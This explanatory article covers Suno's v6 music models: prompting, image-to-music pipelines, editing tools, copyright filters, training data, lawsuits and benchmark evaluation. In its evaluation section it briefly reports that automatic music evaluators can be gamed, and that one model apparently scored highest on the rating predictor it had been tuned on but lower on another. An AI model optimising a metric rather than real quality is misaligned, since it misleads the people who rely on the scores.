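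### Prompts that describe only a feeling

A prompt can also leave out musical terms. Suno's example is "Make a song that feels like midnight on a rooftop". One person might imagine a slow saxophone and another a party with loud dance music. A prompt like this works best for someone who would be happy with either.

*Suno Guide* reports that short prompts gave inconsistent results on the older models. Ten songs generated from "rock, energetic" didn't sound related, while ten from a longer prompt specifying garage rock, distorted bass, shouted male vocals and a rough recording had a recognisable common sound. When a prompt contained more than about seven descriptions, they began to conflict and the music became muddy. These are one person's impressions from Custom mode, not Simple mode, and nobody has repeated the comparison on v6.

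Users can also give the model a reference, such as one of their Suno songs or a playlist. Suno says the v6 family can pick up the feeling of a reference and use it to start something original. The songs in a 12-song playlist have many features in common, and the user may care about only one of them. Asking for "the drum sound of these songs, but slower" gives the model much more information than asking for something similar.

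### From a picture to music

To make music from a picture, developers usually either have one model describe the picture in words and give those words to a music model, or train the music model to use an encoded form of the picture directly.

*LUMIA* (2025) describes a handheld device that turns images into text prompts for a music model. When the user presses a button, the device sends a camera image to GPT-4 Vision, an OpenAI model that interprets images. GPT-4 Vision describes the scene, its main objects and its mood, and suggests a genre, a tempo and a part of the song, such as a verse or chorus. The device adds the user's choice of instruments, combines everything into one sentence and sends it to a music model from Stability AI.

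This approach works with any model that makes music from text, and it makes mistakes easier to find. If a photo of a funeral leads to dance music, the developer can read the description and see whether the error happened there or in the music model. But anything missing from the description can't affect the music. *Art2Mus* (2026), a paper on a system that generates music from artworks, tested several captioning models and rejected some because their descriptions were poor or the wrong length. One rejected caption for a landscape by Camille Pissarro read "The use of light and color suggests a tranquil setting", which would fit many other paintings.

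*Art2Mus* uses the direct approach instead. Software converts the picture into a long list of numbers, and the music model learns to generate music from that list, much as other models do from encoded text. Colours and textures that a caption might leave out can then influence the music. But the model has to be trained on pictures paired with suitable music, and such pairs are rare for paintings.

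The researchers therefore matched existing artworks with existing recordings by computer. In one of their two methods, they generated an image from each recording and compared it with the artwork using CLIP, software that converts images and text into comparable lists of hundreds of numbers. They scored each match by cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the geometric length of each list. With only two numbers per list, a picture encoded as (3, 4) and a recording encoded as (4, 3) would score 24 divided by 25, or 0.96, while the same picture and a recording encoded as (4, −3) would score 0.

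With this method, the scores averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. How good 0.46 is depends on what randomly chosen pairs would score. The scores describe the pairs of artworks and recordings, not the music the finished system makes. Still, they show a basic difficulty with this approach. A model can learn only the connections between pictures and music that its training pairs contain, and here software chose the pairs.

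A model can also turn an image into written music. *Zero-Effort Image-to-Music Generation* (2025) uses a model that processes both pictures and text to write a tune in ABC notation, which represents notes as letters. The method looks up relevant musical examples first and needs no extra training. In the paper's tests, it scored highest for both music quality and how well the music matched the image. People can also read and edit the notes. But notation contains no sound, so a service like Suno would still need another model to produce the audio.

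Video is harder because it changes over time and usually has its own sound. A clip of waves hitting a pier could contribute the sight of the sea, the rhythm of the waves or both. Suno doesn't say which its models use, so it's best to specify. It also doesn't promise that the music will change when the picture does, which matters to someone who needs a soundtrack for a finished film. It may be easier to start with the song and make the video from it, since Brody says clips made with Visuals follow the song's structure and lyrics. Each new clip lasts at most 15 seconds, though.

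Suno has not disclosed how it turns pictures into music. The first approach is a reasonable guess, because Simple mode already includes software that interprets a request and chooses a tool, and the same software could describe a photo in words. Listening to the songs won't show which approach Suno uses. If the lyrics mention the dog in a photo, Suno's software must have recognised the dog, but it could have done that with either approach.

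### How Google's Lyria compares

In February 2026, Google's music model Lyria 3 could also make 30-second tracks from text, photos or videos in the Gemini app (McHugh-Johnson, *6 tips for prompting Lyria 3 in the Gemini app*, 2026). The people in a picture, their clothes and the background could all affect the music.

Lyria 3.5 reached the Gemini app on September 4, five days before the v6 launch. *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic* (McNeal, 2026) reports that users can now choose between short and long tracks. Developers can send up to ten reference images and set when an instrument should enter, according to *Google Lyria 3.5 chega ao Gemini* (Pixel Magazine, 2026). For Lyria 3 Pro, an earlier version, Google Cloud also lists PDF files as an input, so a user could supply a journal entry as a PDF.

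| | Suno's v6 family | Google's Lyria |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes, no stated maximum | Yes, up to ten for developers |
| Video | Yes | Yes with Lyria 3 in February, unclear for Lyria 3.5 |
| Recordings | Up to 8 minutes, or 30 for subscribers | Not among the listed inputs |
| Longest song | 8 minutes | 30 seconds with Lyria 3 Clip, a few minutes with Lyria 3.5 |

Suno and Google now offer much the same thing for a song based on a photo alone, apart from length. Suno's advantage is clearest for people who already have some music, such as a hummed tune or a rough demo. Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Lyria* suggests using images for their "musical mood" and adding details such as tempo and instruments in words. That approach is sensible for Suno too.

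### What Suno blocks

Suno checks uploaded recordings and lyrics for material that users may not have the right to use. It began working with Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings, after it introduced audio uploads and covers, according to Suno's *Ensuring Content Integrity*. It now also uses ACRCloud and Musixmatch. Systems that identify recordings typically reduce each one to a compact pattern, called a fingerprint, and search for it in a database of known music. They can find an exact copy more easily than a new performance of the same tune. Rights holders can also report songs and ask Suno to remove them, according to Suno's *Safety Center*.

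Suno also doesn't allow requests for a known artist or song, but a prompt that includes an artist's name doesn't necessarily fail. Suno replaces the name with a description of musical characteristics, as Shulman explained in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (2026). A request for a famous soul singer might become a request for a warm, powerful voice with brass and slow drums. The result could still remind listeners of that singer, because the description keeps some of what makes the style recognisable. Users who write the description themselves know what description Suno's software receives.

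Google has similar rules for Lyria. It blocks requests for specific artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics, according to Pixel Magazine.

Pictures raise the same problem, since a user could upload a photo of a singer instead of typing the singer's name. In November, Suno introduced filters for Visuals that are meant to block images of specific artists, public figures and copyrighted works. It hasn't said whether these filters also check photos that users attach to a song prompt.

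The audio checks sometimes appear to block people's own music. In June 2026, users reported that Suno had blocked original recordings as matches for existing works, according to Jack Righteous, a consultant's blog. The blog found no official appeal process that was sure to fix the problem. Suno publishes no error rate, and these individual complaints don't show how common such mistakes are.

Checks on what users submit also can't catch every copied song, because a model can reproduce a song from its training data even if the user uploads nothing. On July 31, 2026, a Munich court found that earlier Suno models had memorised six works and produced recognisable copies of them, according to *Suno Guide*. The judgment was not final when the court announced it.

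## How does a user edit, combine and steer songs?

Along with the v6 family, Shulman announced four ways to rework existing songs by describing the result in plain language. Suno already had tools for all four jobs, but users had to find the right one and sometimes combine several.

| Request | Suno's example | What should stay the same | Older tools for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a section | "Change the chorus so it's sung by a gospel choir" | All the other sections | Replace Section |
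| Change a lyric | "Change the lyric from 'love' to 'light'" | Every other line, and the music | Edit Lyrics |
| Make a mashup | Vocals from one song, drums from another, new lyrics, 80s synthwave style | The parts the user names | Mashup, stem separation |
| Sample a riff | "Sample the riff at 0:45, isolate the guitar, build a beat around it" | The guitar riff | Sample, stem separation |

### Changing a section or a lyric

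Before September, subscribers who wanted to change one section of a song opened the Song Editor, dragged across that section and used Replace Section to generate a replacement. Cover was a poor substitute because it remakes the whole song. Extending from just before that section would have discarded the rest of the song.

Replacing a section is difficult because the new audio has to fit at both ends. A new chorus must match the tempo, key and volume of the first verse and lead into the second. For the earlier models, *Suno Guide* recommends allowing two to five attempts for clean transitions.

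Suno's promise to preserve "everything else" clearly covers the verses, but it may not cover the instruments in the chorus, where the choir takes over. Suno generates voices and instruments together, so the model may have to make new drums and guitars along with the choir. Users who like the original drums can ask to keep them.

Subscribers with audio-editing software can run a null test to check what an edit changed. They line up the old and new versions, invert one of them (so that every peak in the sound wave becomes a dip) and play both together. Identical passages cancel out to silence, so anything still audible is a difference. The test works best with WAV files, because MP3 compression adds small differences of its own.

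To change a lyric, subscribers used to highlight the line in the Song Editor and generate it again with new words. Suno's example, changing "love" to "light", is easy because both words have one syllable and start with the same consonant. "Forgiveness" would be harder to fit because it has three syllables and the melody has room for one. Either replacement would spoil a rhyme with "above". If the word is in a repeated chorus, the user should also say whether to change it every time.

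Free users may not have all of these edits because, according to *Suno Guide*, only paying subscribers can replace a section under Suno's price list. That restriction could apply only to the manual tool.

### Combining songs and sampling a riff

Suno's mashup example is contradictory if taken literally, because the original vocal recording can't contain the new lyrics. Suno probably means that the model should keep the singer's voice, and perhaps the melody. A user who wants the original singing would need to leave out the request for new lyrics.

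The older Mashup tool, which Suno released between October 2025 and January 2026, combines two songs. Suno suggested trying very different ones for "happy accidents" and didn't mention choosing parts from each. Users who wanted particular parts could separate both songs into stems and combine them in a music-production program, but they also had to match the tempos. To combine vocals at 90 beats per minute with drums at 120, for example, they had to speed up the vocals by a third or slow down the drums by a quarter. With v6, users can let the model choose the tempo, but it's safer to state it.

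Sampling means building a new track from a short piece of an existing recording. Suno's example combines three jobs that a subscriber could already do: selecting the passage with the Sample tool, extracting the guitar with stem separation and generating a beat to go with it.

The new song could contain the original guitar recording or a close imitation of it, which matters if the user played the guitar. A little evidence suggests that Suno's older stem tool made imitations. In a 2025 forum discussion cited by *Suno Guide*, one user reported that Suno's stems had failed a null test against the full song and guessed that Suno was regenerating them. Suno hasn't confirmed this and has since updated the tool.

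### How Simple mode chooses a tool

Before v6, Simple mode was mainly for making new songs from a description, according to Suno's *Making Music*. To change an existing song, users had to know to use Cover for a new style and Extend for a new ending. Now they can add the song to a Simple mode prompt and describe the change. Suno says the model "figures out the workflow if you want it to".

This is easier for beginners, but a vague request can lead to the wrong tool. "Make this longer and jazzier" could mean adding a jazz ending, which is an extension, or remaking the whole song as a longer jazz piece, which is a cover. "Keep the song as it is and add a one-minute jazz ending" is much less ambiguous.

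Users can still choose the tools themselves, and Suno says Extend, Cover and Replace Section now run on v6. *Suno Guide* recommends the Song Editor for selecting an exact time range and comparing alternatives. A four-second glitch, for example, is easier to mark on the waveform than to describe. The editor can also crop a song, fade it in or out and reorder its sections. Custom mode has settings for choosing a male or female singer, making songs without vocals and excluding instruments.

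### Sliders and Max Mode

Suno added the Variety slider with v6. The other three sliders date from June 2025 and are still available. *Suno Guide* found them listed among the song-making controls in Suno's November 2026 instructions.

| Slider | What it adjusts |
|---|---|
| Variety | How much Suno rewrites the user's style description |
| Weirdness | How conventional or experimental the music is |
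| Style Influence | How closely the music follows the style description |
| Audio Influence | How closely the music follows a recording or song the user supplies |

Variety changes the words that the model receives. In an example from *Suno Guide*, a similar, older Suno feature expanded "indie rock, energetic" into a longer description with driving electric guitars, punchy drums and a bright, raw sound. This expansion helps users who have only a rough idea, but those who have chosen every word may get instruments they didn't request. Setting Variety to 0 leaves the user's description unchanged.

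The Weirdness setting goes from "Safe" to "Chaos", with 50% as normal, according to *V4.5*, a set of Suno help pages for an earlier model. *Suno Guide* found that higher settings on the older models gave more creative but less coherent songs.

Style Influence also starts at 50%. A developer can assign any strength to the middle of a slider, so Digimuziek's *Suno v6* (2026), an article on a Dutch music site, is probably wrong to conclude that Suno ignores half of the style description by default. The article's advice to check this slider when songs sound too generic is still reasonable.

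Max Mode makes v6 "spend more on getting it right", in Suno's words, and uses more credits. Suno recommends it for four purposes:

- songs longer than two minutes
- covers that should stay close to the original
- applying the style of one song to another
- keeping the vocals and style consistent throughout a song

Many pop songs last about three minutes, so the first recommendation covers a large share of finished songs. Suno says standard mode is enough for quick ideas and shorter songs. It makes sense to look for ideas in standard mode, then turn on Max Mode for the version worth keeping.

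### Custom Models and MIDI

Subscribers can train a private version of v6, called a Custom Model, but only on songs they own the rights to. It is ready in about two to five minutes, according to *Suno Guide*. Training a music model from scratch takes far longer, so Suno probably adjusts only a small part of v6. Each subscriber can have up to three Custom Models. The guide recommends training each one on songs in a single style, because a mixture of folk and techno doesn't give it a clear style to imitate.

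Since October 15, Premier subscribers have been able to share a Custom Model with up to ten people. These collaborators can make songs with it using their own credits, but they can't hear the tracks used to create it or share it with others.

Suno hasn't explained how it moved existing Custom Models from v5.5 to v6. Adjustments made to v5.5 probably wouldn't work on a model trained from scratch, so Suno may have repeated the tuning with the stored tracks. An upgraded Custom Model could therefore sound different from the original.

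MIDI input lets users control the notes directly. A MIDI file can hold up to 16 channels of notes and timing, so it can contain separate parts for several instruments. One of Suno's examples turns a file into a string quartet, with an instruction to use the notes and chords exactly as written. MIDI input launched only on v6-wild, which is less predictable, so it is worth checking the result against the score.

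### From a rough idea to a finished song

Suppose a subscriber wants a song about the last bus home but has no melody yet. They start the song in v6-wild and then move it to v6.

1. **Look for ideas.** The songwriter selects v6-wild in Simple mode and asks for a slow song with a low female voice and an unusual rhythm in the chorus. Three standard generations produce six songs.
2. **Choose one.** In the fourth song, the singer comes in half a beat late on every line of the chorus, which suits a tired passenger. The drums are muddy and the song stops suddenly. The songwriter notes what to keep, because v6 might correct the late entries as if they were mistakes.
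3. **Make a cleaner version.** The songwriter switches to v6, adds the song to the prompt and asks for the same melody, lyrics and late entries with soft, clear drums. This is a close cover, so Max Mode is worth trying.
4. **Compare it with the original.** If v6 has moved the singer back onto the beat, the songwriter can use Cover in Custom mode and raise Audio Influence.
5. **Change one section.** The next request is "Change the second verse so only a piano accompanies the singer, and keep everything else".
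6. **Change one word.** A separate request changes "station" to "platform", which has the same number of syllables. With both changes in one request, it would be harder to tell which of them had damaged the chorus.
7. **Fix the ending.** The songwriter asks for a short closing section or adds a fade in the Song Editor, then downloads the song.

*Suno Guide* describes a real song made in a similar way on an earlier model, a folk song about insomnia. The first generation gave one version with the right voice and another with a better chorus. The writer changed the style description and tried again, then extended the song with a piano section. Replacing four seconds where a verse ran abruptly into the chorus took two attempts. The song used 35 credits, 20 of them to find the right sound.

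### What goes wrong

Digimuziek warned five days after the launch that people who copied their v5 prompts into v6 would be disappointed. It says v6 follows detailed descriptions better but gives worse results for vague ones. It also reports that v6 responds to directions in the lyrics, such as a note in square brackets asking for a whispered female voice in one section. But *Suno Guide* notes that Suno has published no instructions for using these bracketed notes with v6, and recommends testing each one before relying on it. Digimuziek lists another prompt guide among its sources, so some of its findings may not come from its own tests.

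According to Digimuziek, typing "no male voice" in the style description can make v6 add a male voice. *Suno Guide* says similar requests were already unreliable on the older models. A likely reason is that descriptions of music usually list what is in a recording, so the training data contains few examples of the word "no". Both sources recommend putting unwanted voices and instruments in the separate Exclude field.

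Digimuziek also found that the two songs from one generation can differ more than songs from two different prompts, so it is easy to mistake a lucky result for a better prompt. *Suno Guide* suggests setting Variety to 0, running each prompt two or three times and trusting only differences that appear every time.

Suno offers a video tutorial for people who miss the older models. The Suno FAQ says it shows "how to achieve the results of your favorite past models", but according to *Suno Guide*, the video's description says "The goal is not to make v6 behave exactly like an older model." The video starts these users on v6-wild and the Variety slider.

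The Voices feature, which lets subscribers use a recorded copy of their own voice in their songs, has also caused confusion. In late November, Suno still instructed users to select v5.5, which they could no longer do. *Suno Guide* recommends loading a voice and checking which models the menu offers.

Any edit to a song made with a retired model now runs on a v6 model, so a new chorus can sound different from the verses around it. Better prompts may not fix this. Covering the whole song with v6 would give every section the same sound, but it would also replace the verses the user wanted to keep.

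## What were the models trained on, and what happened to the older ones?

Suno trained the v6 family "entirely from scratch" and on different data from its predecessors, Brody said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG, and Believe* (2026). He listed two kinds of data, licensed recordings and user data, along with what the team had learned about the qualities people look for in a music model. He called that knowledge the most important of the three.

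A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters. Developers can instead start with an older model's parameters and continue training, in which case the new model keeps much of what the older one learned. If Brody is right, v6 was trained from scratch rather than adapted from v5.5. The older models could still have influenced v6 if Suno trained it on songs they made, and Universal Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment are now suing Suno over that.

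Suno has admitted training its earlier technology on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to Engadget's *Warner Music drops lawsuit against AI music platform Suno*. In July 2026, Paste's *Suno hack reveals millions of songs from YouTube, Genius, and Deezer* described leaked details of this material. A collection that large almost certainly included Warner's recordings, so the old and new data probably overlap. The main changes Suno has described are that it now has Warner's permission and that it used nothing from Universal or Sony.

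### Which music was licensed at launch

Only Warner's catalogue was clearly in the models on September 9. Brody told Axios that Suno had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and user data, and was only then adding music from BMG and Believe. BMG had signed its agreement a month earlier, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. Believe is a French music company that owns TuneCore, a service independent artists use to release their songs.

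| Company | Relationship with Suno | Music in the v6 family at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Warner Music Group | Settled its lawsuit in November 2025 | Recordings that Warner selected |
| BMG | Signed in August 2026 | Suno had begun adding it |
| Believe and TuneCore | Announced a partnership on September 8, 2026 | Suno was adding music from participating artists and labels |
| Universal and Sony | Still suing Suno | None, according to Suno |

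Brody said Warner "has basically figured out which music to hand over". Warner has promised its artists and songwriters control over the use of their names, voices and compositions in new AI songs. That promise, as Engadget quotes it, doesn't mention training on existing recordings, so a Warner artist's album may be in the data without their individual consent.

A finished model stores patterns as parameters, so to add BMG's music Suno has to train the model further or train another one, then replace the version that subscribers use. As a result, v6 in December could differ slightly from v6 in September. Suno does not appear to have announced such an update or said how much music from BMG and Believe the models have been trained on.

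Suno has not published a list of recordings either. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* noted at the launch that Suno had not disclosed which catalogues it used, how much music they supplied or how the training worked. Outsiders therefore can't check that Suno left out Universal and Sony. It is also unclear how leaving them out affects songs they publish, since a Warner artist can record a song published by a Universal company.

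### What Suno learns from its users

Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the user data is preference data, not audio that people upload. Each generation can supply one comparison between two songs made from the same prompt, so if the user prefers one, the reason is probably the music, not the prompt. Suno hasn't said which actions it counts, but playing one song to the end, sharing it or deleting the other would all suggest a preference.

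One comparison is weak evidence, because the user may just have played the better-liked song first, but Suno can collect many of them. It admitted in a court filing that more than 12 million users had generated music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. If each user had run only five generations, Suno would have up to 60 million comparisons.

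Preference data alone can't teach a model to make music. A comparison has only two possible answers, while a three-minute song at CD quality contains nearly 8 million measurements of the sound wave for each stereo channel. The model needs recordings to learn what a trumpet sounds like, and comparisons then help it choose among the things it can already do.

Suno's terms of service allow it to use far more than preferences. They grant Suno a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use everything users submit and everything the models generate for them, including to improve its AI models. Suno says it did not train the v6 family on uploads, but under the terms it needs no further permission to train a model on anything users submit. The terms matter more than that statement when deciding whether to upload an unreleased demo, because musicians can't withdraw the permission later.

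### Did the older models help to train v6?

Suno described its training data more broadly after Universal and Sony sued it again on September 18. *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), an article in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, reports that Suno replied that it had trained v6 on licensed content and on interactions, including its community's contributions and preference signals. A French report, Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026), mentions users' "creations" instead of contributions. Both are translations, so the exact wording is weak evidence, but either word suggests that the training data included more than records of which songs people liked.

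Schwarzkopp takes the reply as confirmation that Suno trained v6 on the output of older models. He also reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (2026) that Shulman said on a Billboard podcast that v6 builds on its predecessors' outputs and user data. At the launch, Suno ruled out uploaded audio but not songs made by its own models, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Even ordinary preference data involves those songs, because a vote is only useful together with the two recordings it compares.

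Universal and Sony call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They allege that Suno used distillation, training v6 on songs generated by its older models, and that the value of their recordings passed through those models and songs into v6. Suno calls the claims fundamentally flawed, both factually and legally.

The strength of the labels' argument depends partly on how Suno used the old songs. If Suno trained v6 to imitate them, v6 could have picked up features of the unlicensed recordings without processing the recordings themselves. If Suno used the songs only to train a reward model, much less would carry over, because v6 would receive only scores from that model. Suno's public statements are consistent with either method. The court has not yet ruled on whether either one infringes copyright.

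### Who gets paid

Brody said Suno would share part of its revenue with its partners from launch day, and that the partners would decide how to distribute it. He declined to disclose the terms. Suno's annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February, so each 1% it shares would give the partners about $3 million a year in total.

Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that the company's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. The Next Web, however, reported that there was no payment structure for artists yet. The two reports seem to be about different payments. Kyncl was describing subscription revenue that reaches artists through Warner, while The Next Web was describing future products built around individual artists, who would be paid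 if they chose to take part.

Brody calls those products "phase two" of the partnerships. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie is already trying out the idea by letting fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno.

Musicians don't necessarily receive a share of the money paid to their record company. In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over money from AI settlements (Tech Times, *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money*, 2026).

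Believe's agreement also means that songs made on Suno can become eligible for release through Believe and TuneCore. Believe had blocked the distribution of music made with Suno in April.

### Why Suno retired the older models

When Suno settled with Warner in November 2025, it agreed to launch licensed models in 2026 and then withdraw the existing ones. Keeping them would also have meant making new songs every day with the models at the centre of several lawsuits.

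On August 10, Suno announced that "all prior models will be retired", which gave subscribers about a month to finish their projects. Shulman wrote in the launch announcement that Suno would retire them "as v6 rolls out", which could mean gradually, while Brody said it would happen on launch day. Suno's current FAQ confirms that they are all gone.

Users can no longer choose a retired model, but Suno may not have deleted it. Suno told the court in October that it was preserving data relevant to the second Universal and Sony case. Retiring the models also doesn't undo any copying during training, so it could not end the lawsuits by itself.

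### What happened to old songs

Users kept their songs but lost the models that made them.

| What the user wants to do | Is it still possible? |
|---|---|
| Play an old song or share a link to it | Yes, and the recording is unchanged |
| Cover, extend, remix or remaster it | Yes, but only with the new models |
| Make another song with the same old model | No |

Before the launch, Suno warned that new versions might "sound different from the original generation". This matters most to people in the middle of a project. Suppose a subscriber had made eight songs of a ten-song album with v5. The last two now have to come from the v6 family, and the singer or the drums may not match. Covering the first eight with v6 would use 80 credits in standard mode, and the subscriber might prefer the original performances.

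Suno also promised "alternative options that will get you close to your old workflow", and after the launch it pointed users to its video tutorial on older sounds. A tutorial can't restore a retired model, because a prompt specifies only part of how a song sounds and the model's parameters determine the rest. Adding an old song to the prompt as a reference should convey more of its sound than a description can, but one of the new models still generates the result.

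### The remaining lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits concern the earlier models, but Universal and Sony's second suit also covers v6. Their first, filed in June 2024, covers 560 recordings. The judge refused to let them add 61,026 more and suggested a separate case, so they filed one over 60,202, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), a page on a site that tracks copyright cases. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per recording, damages in that case could reach about $9 billion. The labels accuse Suno of copying their recordings without permission and bypassing YouTube's protection against downloading. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admits taking training audio from YouTube, but argues that this was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, and accuses the labels of trying to extend a monopoly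 over music. On October 30, Suno asked the court to pause the second case until it rules on fair use in the first. That ruling may not come before the second half of 2027, because the deadline for the motions that could decide the case is June 22, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The music publisher Round Hill sued in August and says its damages could exceed $1 billion. In September, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action over the use of their names and likenesses. Suno says the suit has no merit. In Europe, the German collecting society GEMA won the Munich case over six memorised works, and its Danish counterpart, Koda, has also sued. Canada's SOCAN filed a claim in September.

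## Are the models faster and better, as Suno says?

In August, a month before the launch, Suno wrote that its coming models were better than all its earlier ones "on every metric we've ever measured", but it didn't name the metrics. It also said that in early testing the models worked faster and produced higher-fidelity audio. At the launch, Shulman called them "faster, more expressive and higher quality". Brody told Axios that they also follow detailed instructions better than earlier ones.

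These claims all compare the v6 family with Suno's own older models. Suno also made two claims about its rivals. Shulman wrote that v6-mini delivers "better, faster results than any free model on any music creation platform". In Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*, Brody called the family "subjectively the best models on the market", an opinion that no test could refute. He also said users can listen to a song within seconds of writing a prompt.

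Suno has published no figures to support any of these claims, so the evidence has to come from other people's tests.

### How to judge a music model

The most trusted way to compare music models is a blind paired test. Listeners hear two songs made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose the one they prefer. *Music Arena* (2025), a paper about a public voting site for music models, calls listening studies the gold standard, but notes that they are expensive and hard to compare because their procedures differ. A presentation of *Music Arena* adds that a controlled test is unlike ordinary listening; a catchy song may win after one hearing but become annoying by the tenth.

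With enough votes, researchers can rank many models, usually with the Bradley–Terry method and the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by d points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, or 64% for a 100-point lead. A ranking reflects voters' average taste, so it may be a poor guide for someone who wants a less popular style, such as Bulgarian choral music.

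Small tests can easily mislead. If listeners prefer v6 to another model 55% of the time, a test needs about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% error rate. If the two models were equally good, v6's share of the votes in a test of that size would have a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points (0.5 divided by the square root of 780), and would fall between 46.5% and 53.5% in 95% of tests. Only a result outside that range is good evidence of a difference.

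With 210 comparisons, the result has to exceed 56.8%, and the chance of detecting the same difference drops to about 30%. Larger differences take far fewer comparisons to detect, only about 195 for a true preference of 60%. But these figures assume independent votes. If ten people vote 78 times each on the same few songs, one person's dislike of a singer can affect dozens of votes.

Automatic measures, such as the Fréchet audio distance, are much cheaper. Software converts every song into a list of numbers, then calculates how far the model's songs as a group are from a reference collection of real music. A lower distance is better. With only one number per song, the distance would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the reference songs average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model's songs average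 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), such distances correlate only weakly with human preference, and they depend on the reference collection and on the software that produces the numbers. For example, a model that makes excellent flamenco would score badly against a collection of pop.

Other software predicts the ratings people would give a song. A model tuned on these predictions may earn high scores without sounding better to people. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) warns that "automatic evaluators can be gamed" and includes a listening test for that reason. *YuE2* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rival song model of the same name, may show an example. Among the 17 setups it scored, a model called HeartMuLa came first on SongEval, a rating predictor that HeartMuLa's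 developers had used to tune it. On SongBench, a different predictor, HeartMuLa scored lower than every Suno model in the comparison.

Tests of prompt-following often use CLAP or similar software to compare the song with the prompt. The YuE2 researchers also used an AI model that can process both text and sound. It scored each song from 0 to 5 on every feature the prompt specified, such as genre, tempo or type of voice, and the scores were averaged with more weight on important features. If the genre has a weight of 5 and scores 4, while the tempo has a weight of 1 and scores 1, the average is (5 × 4 + 1 × 1) ÷ 6, or 3.5. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) raises the concern that such judges may score the prompt rather than the music. One check is to pair a song with the wrong prompt and see whether the score falls. Prompt-following tests also don't measure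 whether a song is interesting.

### Are they faster?

There are two waiting times to measure, the time until the song starts playing and the time until it is complete. If a model generates a song from beginning to end, the user can hear the opening while the model generates the rest. Playback won't stop as long as the model generates music faster than the song plays.

Brody's "within seconds" refers to the first of these, which matters to someone who skips through ideas and abandons most of them after the opening line. Anyone who wants to edit or download the song has to wait until it is complete, and Brody didn't say how long that takes.

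The only available figure for the older models is rough. Hugging Face's *Suno API*, a user-written page on a site for sharing AI models, gives a typical time of about 110 seconds for two songs with models from v4 to v5.5. It describes access through Apiframe, an outside service, so the figure may include delays that Suno's own users didn't have. If v6 also took 110 seconds to finish but started playing after five seconds, Brody's statement would be true even though v6 completed songs no sooner.

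Nobody appears to have published timings with a stated method for v6, v6-wild or v6-mini. A subscriber could time all three by running the same prompt for the same length of song on each, several times and at different hours. The older models can no longer make songs, so nobody outside Suno can time them under the same conditions.

The claim that v6-mini is faster than every free rival is also unclear, because Suno hasn't specified whether it means the time taken to finish a track or the amount of music generated per second. A model that takes 10 seconds to make a 30-second clip finishes sooner than one that takes 40 seconds to make a three-minute song, but it generates only 3 seconds of music per second of waiting, compared with 4.5 for the other model.

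### v6 and v6-mini against their rivals

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a ranking of songs with vocals that includes v6 and v6-mini. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, only votes from the company's own vetted evaluators count. They hear two songs without knowing which models made them and must listen to at least ten seconds of each before voting. The company adjusts all songs to about the same loudness because louder songs could otherwise have an advantage. Each model writes its own lyrics and makes one song per prompt, about three minutes long where possible. The company says it accepts no payment for listings or favourable results.

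The table shows selected results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* as of November. The last column converts the scores into expected votes, assuming the usual Elo scale.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Expected share of votes for v6-mini against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1126–1162 | 48% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1114–1150 | – |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 1084–1120 | 54% |
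| Google Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 1033–1069 | 61% |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 998–1034 | 66% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | Fixed reference point | 68% |

Suno's two models, each with more than 3,000 votes, rank above the 11 models from other companies on the list, whether free or not. This is good evidence for Brody's opinion of v6 and for the quality half of the claim about v6-mini.

But "any free model" includes many that aren't on this list, such as YuE2, which anyone can download. In the YuE2 researchers' own listening test, it did about as well as v6-wild, so it could rival v6-mini, but nobody has published a comparison of YuE2 and v6-mini.

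The ranking also suggests that free users may not be missing much. The 12-point gap between v6 and v6-mini corresponds to about 52% of votes for v6, which is close enough to even that it could be due to chance. A direct test would need about 4,900 comparisons to confirm a true preference of 52%. The gap may be wider for people who write detailed requests. Some of Artificial Analysis's prompts come from users, who are limited to 200 characters, and prompts that short don't test v6's supposed strength, precision.

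The ranking doesn't include v6-wild or any older Suno model. On September 23, Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* had v5.5 in second place with 1171 points and v5 in fourth with 1137, so Suno was already near the top before the v6 family. v5.5's higher score doesn't show that it is better than v6, which has 1144 points in the other ranking, because the two lists cover different kinds of music, use different reference points and come from different voters.

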